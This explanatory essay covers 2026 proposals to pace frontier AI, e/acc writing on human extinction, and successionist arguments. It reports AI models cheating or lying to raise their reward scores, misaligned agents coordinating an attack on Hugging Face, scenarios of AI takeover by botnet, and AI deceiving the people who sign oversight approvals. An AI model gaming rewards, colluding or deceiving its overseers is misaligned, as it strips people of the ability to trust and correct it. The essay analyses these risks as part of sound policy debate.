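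However, any one of the three bodies could stop the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign. That much central power conflicts with a philosophy of decentralisation, and a shutdown might harm hospitals or power companies that had come to depend on AI.

Buterin calls both proposals temporary stopgaps, because he expects laptops to match the supercomputers of about five years earlier. If the supply of chips and the efficiency of training both doubled each year, effective computing power would recover from a 90 per cent cut in 1.7 years and from a 99 per cent cut in 3.3. He wants to use the delay to build defences. If superintelligence is close, d/acc may therefore require something very like a pause.

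### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reports that they wanted the option of a slowdown but were not yet calling for one. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter.

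John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed it partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Companies that would slow down if their rivals also slowed down need that kind of knowledge before they can trust each other.

Amodei called for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what misaligned agents can do together. He worries that in six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposes three steps:

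1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

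Anthropic committed only to the first step. The evaluators would get desks, badges and company laptops, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023 made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the weak models of the time. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that researchers have much more capable models, he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

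He says that pacing doesn't mean halting, and that progress will still seem fast. Whether that is true depends on when the slowdown starts. If a dangerous capability is T months away at the present speed, and developers slow to a fraction s of that speed, they gain:

extra time = T × (1/s − 1)

| Speed compared with now | Danger 6 months away | Danger 12 months away | Danger 24 months away |
|---|---|---|---|
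| 90% | 0.7 months | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |
| One half | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| One third | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
| One fifth | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

The later pacing begins, the closer it has to be to a pause. If the danger is 12 months away at full speed, developers have to halve their speed to gain a year. If it is six months away, they have to slow to a third of full speed to gain one year and to a fifth to gain two.

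Companies would also need a way to measure their speed. Inspectors can count chips, but outsiders can't easily tell when a company's researchers have found a better training method. This is an important reason to put evaluators inside companies.

### What companies and governments did next

The same day, Sam Altman agreed that companies needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward" and linked it to his company's call for an industry standards body, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*.

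These replies fell short of full agreement. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft head Satya Nadella supported independent auditors but said a handful of entities must not control AI. Meta head Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety concerns, as ETV Bharat reported on 15 September.

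The American and Chinese governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Auditing does not itself slow development, though it could make it easier to check whether a company had slowed down.

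By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit both recursive self-improvement and the pace of frontier AI. Zvi records that in the same month Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out, and Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. None of this broke the September pledges, because Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit evaluators but had not promised to release models more slowly.

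### Why Christiano would slow down now

Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that made ChatGPT possible. He headed safety at the American government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto on the risk that AI will take over.

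He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people can no longer stop them. In the lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin have published, he says the risk of a takeover within three years is high. If developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes the risk will be much lower than that, but thinks it would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

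Paul Christiano told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the risk for the next year alone was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", as quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026). He says any such number is a subjective opinion, since nobody has a model that could calculate it.

Christiano's argument starts with how AI is trained. Companies reward models for high scores, and models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and didn't aim for a complete takeover.

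Many people probably doubt that such an incident could grow into a takeover, and Zvi considers this a central disagreement. He lists several ways it could end better. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking further control, or people might notice the problem in time to fix it.

Christiano wants to slow down now because he thinks slowing down will be harder later. The leading labs have weak security, so if one of them built a dangerous model and held it back, someone might steal it. If the lab spends 16 months on safety work and the chance of theft is 5 per cent a month, the chance of a theft in that time is 56 per cent. A theft would put the lab in a close race with a thief who might be less careful. This risk is a serious problem for Nick Bostrom's advice to build AGI quickly and pause before deploying it.

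Zvi understands Christiano to want a pause in frontier algorithmic progress until security and alignment are ready, which is stricter than Amodei's plan. But Christiano also cites Anthropic and METR data consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in speed over the previous six to twelve months. If so, halving that speed would only return it to the level of a year or so earlier, which hardly anyone would have called a halt.

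He also doesn't think people could simply shut AI down if it became dangerous. They would have to agree to do it, and AI systems might disrupt their efforts to coordinate, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). A country or company that stopped using AI would also be at risk from others that didn't. Buterin's weekly signatures are vulnerable to interference from AI too, because a sufficiently capable system could try to deceive or persuade the people who sign.

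### Whether pacing would create a cartel

An agreement to improve AI more slowly could act like a cartel, in which competitors agree to restrict what they sell, usually to keep prices and profits high. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would destroy new companies and protect established ones such as Anthropic. It also questions the independence of evaluators such as METR. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the article says that part of METR's funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

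The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar objection to Amodei's earlier proposals, including restrictions on open-source AI. It compares them to approval rules that drug companies design to keep cheaper generics off the market.

Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American competition law might prevent labs from agreeing to pause. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of legal trouble may discourage even joint safety tests that clearly do good. Amodei wants the government to help with this legal problem. Altman says companies can start work on safety without waiting for an exemption, which is more plausible for shared standards than for an agreement to slow down.

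Whether pacing protects the leading companies depends on how governments design it. If every company has to work at half speed, a three-month lag becomes six months, but a limit only on frontier models lets companies further back catch up. Inspection costs could also protect the leaders. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Few start-ups could afford that, so a fair law would have to exempt companies far from the frontier or pay for their inspections.

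Critics who favour regulation also distrust Amodei's role. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that an unrestrained race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei answers both groups by proposing a law that would cover every American frontier company, including those that won't cooperate. Such a law would answer Karpf's objection if legislators wrote it independently of the industry. It would be less likely to satisfy accelerationists, who expect large companies to influence the rules anyway.

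### Whether anyone could enforce it

Advocates of a pause worry that companies will keep their promises only while doing so requires little sacrifice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi praises the commitment to embedded evaluators but finds that the labs are not giving them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also expects that a company could meet the legal requirements with a risk report that reveals little.

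Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Unlike a banking regulator, however, a private evaluator cannot penalise a company and can only report what it finds, possibly to the company that pays it. Publishing a critical report may embarrass a company into changing course, and evaluators who learn the work now could later help enforce a law. Amodei says that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, but his proposed legal limits had not become law by December.

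Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed it could do so safely. Zvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states applies only to a pause they don't join, and that Amodei hasn't explained how Anthropic would discover it was wrong about safety.

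Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would, he disagrees with pause advocates about whether such a pause is achievable. If he wouldn't, he disagrees with them about whether building superintelligence now is worth the risk.

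## What effective accelerationists have said about human extinction

Critics of e/acc often say that it wants humanity to go extinct, and supporters usually call this a smear. Both sides can quote the founders, partly because people use the word "extinction" for at least five different futures:

1. AI kills everyone. Anyone who welcomes this wants extinction in the plainest sense. Someone who accepts some risk of it in exchange for cures or wealth may be reckless, but they don't want extinction any more than a fast driver wants a crash.
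2. Humans die out without violence, perhaps because they have too few children. Someone who welcomes this wants extinction but not killing.
3. Humans change into something else, for example by moving their minds onto computers. *Homo sapiens* might end as a species, but if the people themselves survive the change, welcoming it is very different from wanting anyone dead. They might not survive it, since a computer copy of a person could turn out to be someone else.
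4. AI descendants outlive humans. A person can be glad that AI would carry on after an asteroid strike without hoping for the asteroid. But someone who wants AI to take humanity's place does want extinction, whatever they call it.
5. Humans survive but lose the ability to direct events, which is disempowerment. Someone who welcomes this doesn't want extinction, although permanent disempowerment could still be an existential catastrophe.

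Émile P. Torres, who has written a history of ideas about human extinction, separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be terrible if it brought suffering and early death, but they disagree about the state that follows. Torres leans towards the view that the absence of humans adds nothing bad, because nobody would be there to suffer from it. Others count the loss of everything that later generations would have had. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes", even though it would kill nobody. A third group thinks a world without humans would be better, but most of them also reject killing people to bring it about. So someone may be sincerely horrified by mass killing and still not mind whether humanity continues.

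People also disagree about who counts as human. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", and the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill include non-biological descendants whose moral status is at least comparable to ours. None of the three belongs to e/acc. By their definitions, an AI that killed every living person and took their place might not have caused human extinction. Two people who both promise to prevent human extinction can therefore want incompatible futures.

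### Land on the end of the human

Nick Land wrote about humanity's end much more bluntly than the founders of e/acc did later. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he predicted that nothing human would survive the near future. He described capital and machine intelligence as a single process that uses people while they are useful and then dissolves them. His essays mix philosophy with science fiction, so it is hard to tell how literally he meant this, and "dissolving" could mean killing people, merging with them or making them irrelevant. But he didn't promise humans a lasting place in any of these futures or suggest that anyone should try to prevent them.

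This is good evidence of Land's views but weak evidence of e/acc's. The founders of e/acc share his view of capitalism as a form of intelligence, but someone can hold that view without thinking that humans are finished. Land has since expressed support for e/acc and evidently saw some of his own thinking in it, but that doesn't show that its founders agree with him about the fate of humans.

### What the founders wrote about biology

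In July 2022, Beff Jezos and bayeslord wrote in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". A substrate is whatever a mind runs on, such as brain cells or computer chips. They contrast their view with transhumanism, the movement to extend human abilities and lifespans with technology. They call it "awfully anthropocentric" to treat transhumanism as the only moral path, and they expect people to eventually see that position as they now see the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth.

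In the 2022 notes, Verdon, writing as Jezos, also calls himself a post-humanist, though he attributes this position only to "parts of e/acc". He holds it because he thinks minds must move to non-biological substrates to spread to the stars.

Jezos and bayeslord describe this move with the word "transduced", which is ambiguous. A microphone transduces a voice into an electrical signal that preserves the speaker's words. The founders may hope that human minds will move into machines in the same way, changing humans into something else. Or they may hope that engineers will build new minds as AI descendants, which human beings may or may not be around to see. In the notes, they don't say which they mean, or what would happen to people who would rather stay biological.

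In the notes, Jezos and bayeslord neither call for anyone's death nor say that human survival matters for its own sake. They reject keeping humanity "in our current state", but hardly any of their opponents want that. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky says that his fears about AI don't depend on wanting to preserve biological humans.

They also argue that human intelligence would never have appeared if every species among our ancestors had feared "evolutionary forks". A reader of the notes objected that evolution doesn't need to destroy the older species, since many of our relatives are still alive. That is true, but every other human species, including the Neanderthals, is extinct, and people decide how much forest chimpanzees keep. The fork was good for humans, but that gave Neanderthals no reason to welcome it. If AI is the next fork, the Neanderthals' fate suggests extinction for humans, and the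 chimpanzees' suggests disempowerment.

Another critic objects to valuing something more abstract than people, such as the growth of intelligence or complexity. If the more advanced side deserves to win because it is more advanced, the same reasoning would have favoured colonisers over the people they conquered and enslaved. Supporters of e/acc can reply that conquest wasted human talent and made the world less intelligent overall. But that objection to conquest depends on its effect on total intelligence, so they would have to drop it if conquest had raised the total.

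A different founding text suggests that effective accelerationists do not want humans to die out. It lists four goals for civilisation, one of which is to increase human flourishing through policies that encourage population growth and economic growth. The others are to use more energy, build AGI and travel between the stars "so that humanity can spread beyond the earth".

Bloomberg reporter Ellen Huet found some of the movement's ideas "deeply unsettling". She pointed to Verdon's post-humanism and to the view that natural selection could lead AI to "replace us as the dominant species". The founders' writing supports her description, but a species can lose its dominance without dying out. Her worry applies directly to human disempowerment, and to extinction only if a dominant AI has no use for humans.

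Torres groups e/acc with transhumanism, longtermism and several other ideologies, and has suggested that some versions of these are pro-extinctionist. The suggestion depends on using "human" to mean *Homo sapiens*. By that definition, it has some merit as a criticism of the passages about substrates, which leave room for a future without *Homo sapiens*. But the criticism applies about as well to many of e/acc's fiercest opponents, who would also accept posthuman descendants under the right conditions, so it doesn't distinguish e/acc from its accusers.

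### The posts by Beff Jezos

The most serious accusation concerns what Verdon posted as Beff Jezos. In December 2023, just after *Forbes* had identified him, Zvi said that Jezos supports things Jezos himself thinks are likely to kill all humans, and says he is fine with that. Zvi expected Jezos to accept this description as accurate, and said Jezos believed such an outcome would be good.

Readers on LessWrong compared Zvi's charge with what Jezos had written. One thought the tweet under discussion implied some kind of transhumanism, not necessarily extinction. Another complained that Zvi had spent more time on what Yudkowsky thinks Jezos believes than on what Jezos says he believes, and quoted the notes' passages on biology, consciousness and forks. These passages show that Jezos would accept a future without biological humans, but not that he expects AI to kill anyone, as Zvi's charge requires.

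A LessWrong reader passed on a fuller explanation from a defender of e/acc, who described it as a philosophy of "alignment by default". According to the defender, supporters trust markets to produce AI that is good for people, so they don't believe acceleration will lead to mass killing, which they would consider an enormous loss. But if an asteroid wiped out humanity, or people stopped having enough children, they would be glad that conscious machines remained. The defender called it disingenuous to treat this as approval of murderous AI.

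That position is coherent and fits the notes better than Zvi's version does, but it relies heavily on the market to keep AI safe. Someone with no attachment to biological humans is in a very different position if they also doubt that markets will do this. The defender gives good reasons to think that Verdon doesn't want a massacre, but not that his policy would avoid one.

Verdon has also made his posts hard to interpret. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he says the movement enjoys keeping people unsure whether it is serious. He also recalls thinking of Jezos as a character who took Verdon's thoughts and pushed them "to a bit more extreme", so a given post is not necessarily his considered opinion. But he says the jokes were a way to sneak in what he considered deep truths, so he can't dismiss the main ideas as jokes.

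### Whether caring about consciousness is enough

Some critics say that Jezos doesn't care whether the machines that come after us are conscious. The LessWrong reader who copied out the notes called this "literally entirely false", and the text supports that reader. Jezos and bayeslord want to spread "the light of consciousness" and treat consciousness as something that appears once intelligence becomes complex enough. Verdon again talked about "the preciousness of consciousness in our universe" in his interview with Fridman.

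If Verdon wants as much consciousness as possible, he has a reason to object to the death of eight billion conscious people. But that goal doesn't favor humans over other conscious beings, so a large enough population of conscious machines would outweigh the loss.

His untested prediction that conscious machines will beat unconscious "zombie" ones could also be wrong. One LessWrong commenter thinks self-awareness probably gives a mind an advantage but doubts that fun or happiness helps much. If so, competition might produce machines that are conscious and miserable. Another commenter thinks the first AGI will probably not be conscious, in which case anyone who wants to preserve the light of consciousness should be in less of a hurry to build it.

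A LessWrong essay comparing views of extinction makes a related argument for delay. Extinction is irreversible, and people still know little about what they would be leaving behind, so waiting keeps more options open. The essay also questions whether AI successors would build larger civilisations, as e/acc expects, because they might instead fight each other and waste their resources indefinitely. A supporter of e/acc who cares only about the long-term growth of intelligence should therefore want to know whether AI successors would cooperate before humans disappear.

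### Yudkowsky's model of Verdon's position

Yudkowsky thinks he and Verdon agree about what will happen but disagree about whether it would be bad. He predicts that a superintelligence that killed humanity "will not want other happy minds around, or even to become happy itself". He thinks Verdon doesn't care enough about this prediction to dispute it, and imagines him saying, "I'm happy so long as entropy increases faster than it otherwise would."

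Yudkowsky also described a reply that would change his mind about Verdon. Verdon could say that he expects AIs of almost any design to care about other sentient minds, to experience the universe with wonder, and to raise humans to the AIs' level on request, and that he would stop supporting their development if he came to think otherwise. The two would then have a factual dispute about what AI will be like, which evidence could help settle. One LessWrong reader who rejects Yudkowsky's fears answered that, with some caveats, this was close to what they believed.

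The comment about entropy is the weakest part of the model. Another LessWrong commenter compared e/acc's view of entropy to how Objectivists, the followers of Ayn Rand, view money. Objectivists treat earning money as a sign that a person is doing something right, but they don't think money is good in itself. The notes fit this comparison fairly well, because Jezos and bayeslord want energy to serve civilisation.

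Yudkowsky is also wrong to think that Verdon accepts his predictions. Verdon told Fridman that he doubts AI will suddenly learn to build microscopic robots once it reaches human level. He had spent nearly a decade applying AI to the engineering of matter, and said it is much harder than his opponents believe. An AI would need large amounts of data, either from nature or from accurate simulations, and both are expensive. This is a real argument against one route to extinction, but it doesn't rule out slower routes, or an AI that gains power with things that already exist, such as computers and money.

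However, part of Yudkowsky's model fits the record. Verdon hasn't made the promise Yudkowsky asked for, to stop supporting AI development if he learned that the successors would be worthless. In the interview, he gave reasons to think humans would do well, but he didn't say what would change his mind.

### What Verdon said under his own name

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, released on 29 December 2023, Fridman asked Verdon whether he was concerned that AI would replace humans. Verdon didn't answer yes or no, but said that "we may dilute ourselves", because many workers might be AI, and that people who combined with AI would achieve much more growth and prosperity. He thought that "the most likely future is one where humans augment themselves with AI", and that they would live alongside AI that had no biological basis.

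Fridman then raised an objection from Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks agrees that AI development resembles evolution, but he thinks natural selection will favour AIs over humans and could lead to human extinction. He expects competition to reward selfish AIs, which would lack the restraints that kinship and moral norms place on people.

Verdon replied that people are selecting the AI models. Companies keep running those that are useful to their customers and switch off the rest, much as people once bred dogs from wolves. He said humans together with AI make a powerful combination, and that "it's not clear to me that pure AI would select out that combination".

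The comparison with dogs depends on who chooses. Dogs became friendly because people controlled which animals they fed and bred. If AI-run companies come to buy most AI services, their needs will shape AI more than people's needs do. As an invented example, suppose these companies make 1 per cent of purchases now, and their spending doubles each year while people's spending grows by 3 per cent. After seven years they would make just over half of all purchases. Verdon wants AI to spread through the economy quickly, but the more it spreads, the less he can rely on human customers to shape it.

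Humans may also stop adding anything to the combination. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone. Today's chess programs are so strong that human help adds little or nothing. Running a company is much less clearly defined than playing chess, so people may remain useful there for longer, but the chess precedent gives no reason to think they will remain useful indefinitely.

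Verdon gave other signs that he cares about people. He said humanity has a responsibility to grow because of "the future humans we could carry". He counted a monopoly on AI by governments and a few companies among the biggest existential risks. It would be odd to worry so much about tyranny over humans if he were content for them all to die. When Fridman asked for his p(doom), he refused to give a number. He thinks the world is too chaotic to calculate one, and that people naturally pay too much attention to frightening futures. His refusal isn't evidence that he would accept extinction or that extinction is unlikely.

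Verdon was less protective of human control. He said that giving up "a bit of agency" to machines had helped people understand the universe, and he wanted large language models to have free speech because they would eventually "make good points about how to steer systems in our civilization". He opposes putting one enormous AI in charge and expects many smaller systems to work better. That might prevent a dictatorship, but people could still lose control to thousands of competing AIs that nobody understood. Verdon didn't discuss this possibility, and of the five futures, it is probably the one his policies do least to avoid.

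Elsewhere in the interview he said that the world will end up in "whatever configuration of matter or information leads to maximal growth". He expects that configuration to include humans, and most of his evidence that he isn't indifferent to them rests on that expectation. But if pure AI turned out to grow faster, his principle would favour pure AI. The interview therefore supports his defenders' account of what he expects to happen, but it also supports his critics' view that he would put growth before humans if he had to choose.

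His posts as Jezos may exaggerate his views, but he may also have been more cautious in the interview and softened them. He had just revealed himself as the head of a start-up, and he told Fridman that it was frightening when journalists contacted his investors. He also said that the anonymous account had let him think more freely.

Verdon discussed similar subjects in a 2024 Bankless podcast episode, *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)*, which has chapters titled "Domesticating AI" and "AI Humans vs. Humans". The physicist Steve Hsu also interviewed him for Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, which is undated and was recorded in collaboration with the makers of a documentary. Its chapters include "Accelerate or Die" and "Debating Doom Narratives". The chapter titles suggest that Verdon's interests haven't changed much, but they don't show whether he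 still holds the views on biology that he published in 2022.

### The people who only use the label

Most people who call themselves e/acc may disagree with the founder, Jezos, about extinction. Zvi accused Jezos of supporting actions likely to kill everyone, but added that, according to surveys, only about 15 per cent of people with e/acc in their Twitter profiles endorsed that position. The figure is rough, and 15 per cent would still be a remarkable share, but it means the accusation is false for the large majority. Zvi thinks most of them want people to survive and haven't properly thought through what acceleration might do.

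The movement's structure encourages this variety. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc has "no formal org whatsoever" and that he shouldn't control it. He described it as a thin framework from which people could develop "forks", a software term for separate versions of the same code. He counted Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration as one of them, although Buterin worries that AI could disempower humanity. Studio Dirt quotes a joke from September 2023 in which someone challenges Jezos to name ten e/acc forks. Another person on Twitter called such labels "pronouns for tech people". Someone may add one to a profile for much the same reason they join in other online jokes.

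Some defenders conclude that e/acc is only a meme, so it makes no sense to ask what it believes about extinction. Zvi rejects this because the movement has manifestos and treats people who disagree as enemies. He is right that the founders made claims others can examine. They can't publish principles, invite people to join and then deny that the principles mean anything. But their followers never had to sign those principles, and many probably wanted only cheaper energy, faster medicine and fewer regulations.

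## Whether AI should succeed or govern humans

The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc) left it unclear whether they want humans to stay in charge of the future. Others in the AI industry, many with no connection to e/acc, have been more explicit. Successionists think it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Handoverists think humans will or should give AI control of the future, though humans may survive. Neither view requires developing AI quickly, since someone who wants AI to inherit the world has good reason to care which AI does.

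### Page, Sutton and Faggella

In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page argued to Elon Musk that people should let digital minds take over, and accused Musk of "speciesism" when he disagreed, as Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Émile P. Torres quotes a fuller version of Page's argument, in which digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and setting it free is "almost certain to be good". That wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, who heard them argue and wrote about it later, so Page might have put it differently.

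Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), argues mainly that nobody can prevent AI from succeeding humans. He gave four reasons in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no government or shared view that would let it act as one, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at human-level intelligence, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Torres also quotes him saying that AI might "displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist" the succession.

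Sutton's last reason is the most doubtful, because although intelligence helps people gain power, few heads of government are the cleverest people in their countries. Even if all four reasons are right, it doesn't follow that people shouldn't resist. Patients accept treatment even though everyone dies eventually. Sutton's argument also doesn't show whether succession will kill everyone in ten years or happen with people's agreement in a thousand, which are very different outcomes.

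Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, is more selective about what should replace humanity. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take their place. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea in New York, which Samuel attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it, and asked whether AI might carry it further. Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were in the audience. Attending didn't imply agreement. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, went to argue that AI should remain a tool. Because a successor might not be worthy, anyone who accepts Faggella's idea has a reason to oppose a race to build whatever comes first.

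### The argument for replacement

Page and Faggella seem to rely on roughly this argument:

1. A being matters morally because of what it can experience or value, whatever its species.
2. AI systems could have much richer experiences than humans, and there could be far more of them.
3. The more value a future contains, the better it is.
4. Humans who stayed in control, or kept using resources that AI could use better, would prevent some of that value from existing.
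5. It would therefore be better for AI to replace humans.

The first premise is the strongest. If a machine could suffer, it would be wrong to torment it, even if its mind ran on silicon instead of brain cells. Page's charge of speciesism goes further and likens a preference for humans to racism. Persuasion's *Yes, Human Beings Are Exceptional*, an essay about animals, argues that racism is evil because the differences it treats as morally important are superficial. Whether humans and machines differ in ways that matter is still an open question. But even a machine that mattered as much as a person would only have a claim to decent treatment, and feeling joy more intensely than humans do would not entitle it to what they have.

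The fourth premise is much weaker. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, argues that people should engineer their own extinction so that artificial creatures with better lives can have the planet's resources. But one planet is a tiny part of what an advanced civilisation could use. AI could settle every star in the local supercluster except the Sun, giving up about one ten-trillionth of them by Nick Bostrom's estimate, and nobody would have to die. A successionist can answer that humans in control might refuse to let AI settle the other stars, but that would be an argument for sharing the universe with machines rather than for human extinction.

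### If the successor feels nothing

If the machines aren't conscious, the successionists' argument becomes a case against succession. Replacing people who have experiences with machines that have none would destroy everything of value under the first premise, however intelligent the machines were.

Nobody has a reliable test for whether an AI feels anything. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of descriptions of feelings, so they can describe feelings convincingly whether or not they have any. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out, because AIs trained on human text would keep the human spirit alive in some sense. But a library also preserves human text, and a library without readers would be a poor substitute for the people who wrote its books.

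A successionist could accept the uncertainty and treat replacement as a gamble. Let v be how many times more valuable than a human future the machine future would be if the machines had good lives, and suppose that unconscious machines would be worth nothing and miserable ones would be as bad as happy ones are good. Leaving aside the harm to people now alive, replacement is better on average only if:

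(chance of good lives − chance of miserable lives) × v > 1

If the chance of good lives is 10 per cent and there is no chance of miserable ones, the machine future has to be more than 10 times as valuable as the human one. If the chance of misery rises to 9 per cent, it has to be more than 100 times as valuable. If both chances are 10 per cent, no value is large enough. Successionists usually imagine that the machine future would be vastly more valuable, perhaps billions of times. The decision to end humanity would then depend on whether good lives are even slightly more likely than miserable ones, and nobody knows how to estimate that difference.

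### The people already alive

The third premise considers total value without regard to who loses it. Few people would let a government kill a million citizens to make room for two million happier ones, and the same objection applies if the newcomers are machines. A successionist who thinks only totals matter has to accept the killing, at least in principle. Other successionists have to limit the argument to peaceful routes, such as people freely choosing to have fewer children. That version is much easier to defend, but its supporters would have to wait for people to choose it, and people might refuse.

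*AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, an issue of Zvi's newsletter, reproduces an online exchange about humans giving way to a more intelligent species. One person wrote that they would prefer their child to live, and Michael Druggan called this "selfish". The accusation is odd because the AI has not been built, so a parent who wants their child to live takes nothing from anyone who exists. Someone who gives the lives of possible beings the same weight as real ones could still call the parent selfish, but would also have to call couples selfish for stopping at two children.

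Druggan went on to say that in his ideal future humans live peacefully alongside superintelligence. He doesn't regard extinction as "an upside in and of itself", but he thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to justify the risk, including the risk to other people's children. It is therefore more accurate to object that he has no right to take that risk for others than to call him an extinctionist.

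### A humanist reply

Samuel answers successionists by asking to whom the machine future would be more valuable. She writes that value is "always value to someone", and that humans are valuable to themselves. If she is right, there is no impersonal value that humans could increase by letting machines replace them.

I think this counts against the idea that humans have a cosmic duty to die out. But a conscious machine would also be someone, and its life would be valuable to it. Her reply gives people a reason to protect themselves, but it doesn't justify mistreating machines that can feel.

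Samuel also admits that humanists have been bad at saying what they want humans to become. Pope Leo's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* urges people to "remain profoundly human", and Samuel takes this kind of response to mean using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. She finds it inadequate because humans have always changed. Farming, for example, changed the shape of their jaws. At the symposium, though, a biologist told her that only a select group would make it through a merger with AI. A humanist can welcome a person's choice to get a brain implant and still fight a merger in which some people decide to leave others out of the next stage of evolution.

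### How competition could end human control

Most of the argument in late 2026 was about a future in which humans survive and AI is in charge. Dean Ball, who leads a strategic futures team at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI policy, lectured on it at Harvard on 22 October. He said the industry had reached a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this consensus because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good, and added that he despises the consensus.

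OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay Ball adapted from the lecture, explains how this might happen. He imagines a company whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and run factories better than human competitors can, even those who use AI. If human managers only slow the company down, they have a strong incentive to stop managing. When every company faces the same incentive, humans lose control of commerce without anyone deciding that they should, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

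As AI makes fewer mistakes, companies have a stronger incentive to stop paying people to check its decisions, even if the AI is honest and the managers mean well. Suppose each check costs $50, the AI makes a serious mistake in one decision out of 100, and the person checking catches half of the mistakes. The company then pays for 200 checks, or $10,000, to prevent one mistake, so checking makes sense only if a mistake costs more than that. If the AI improves until it makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, preventing one costs $1 million.

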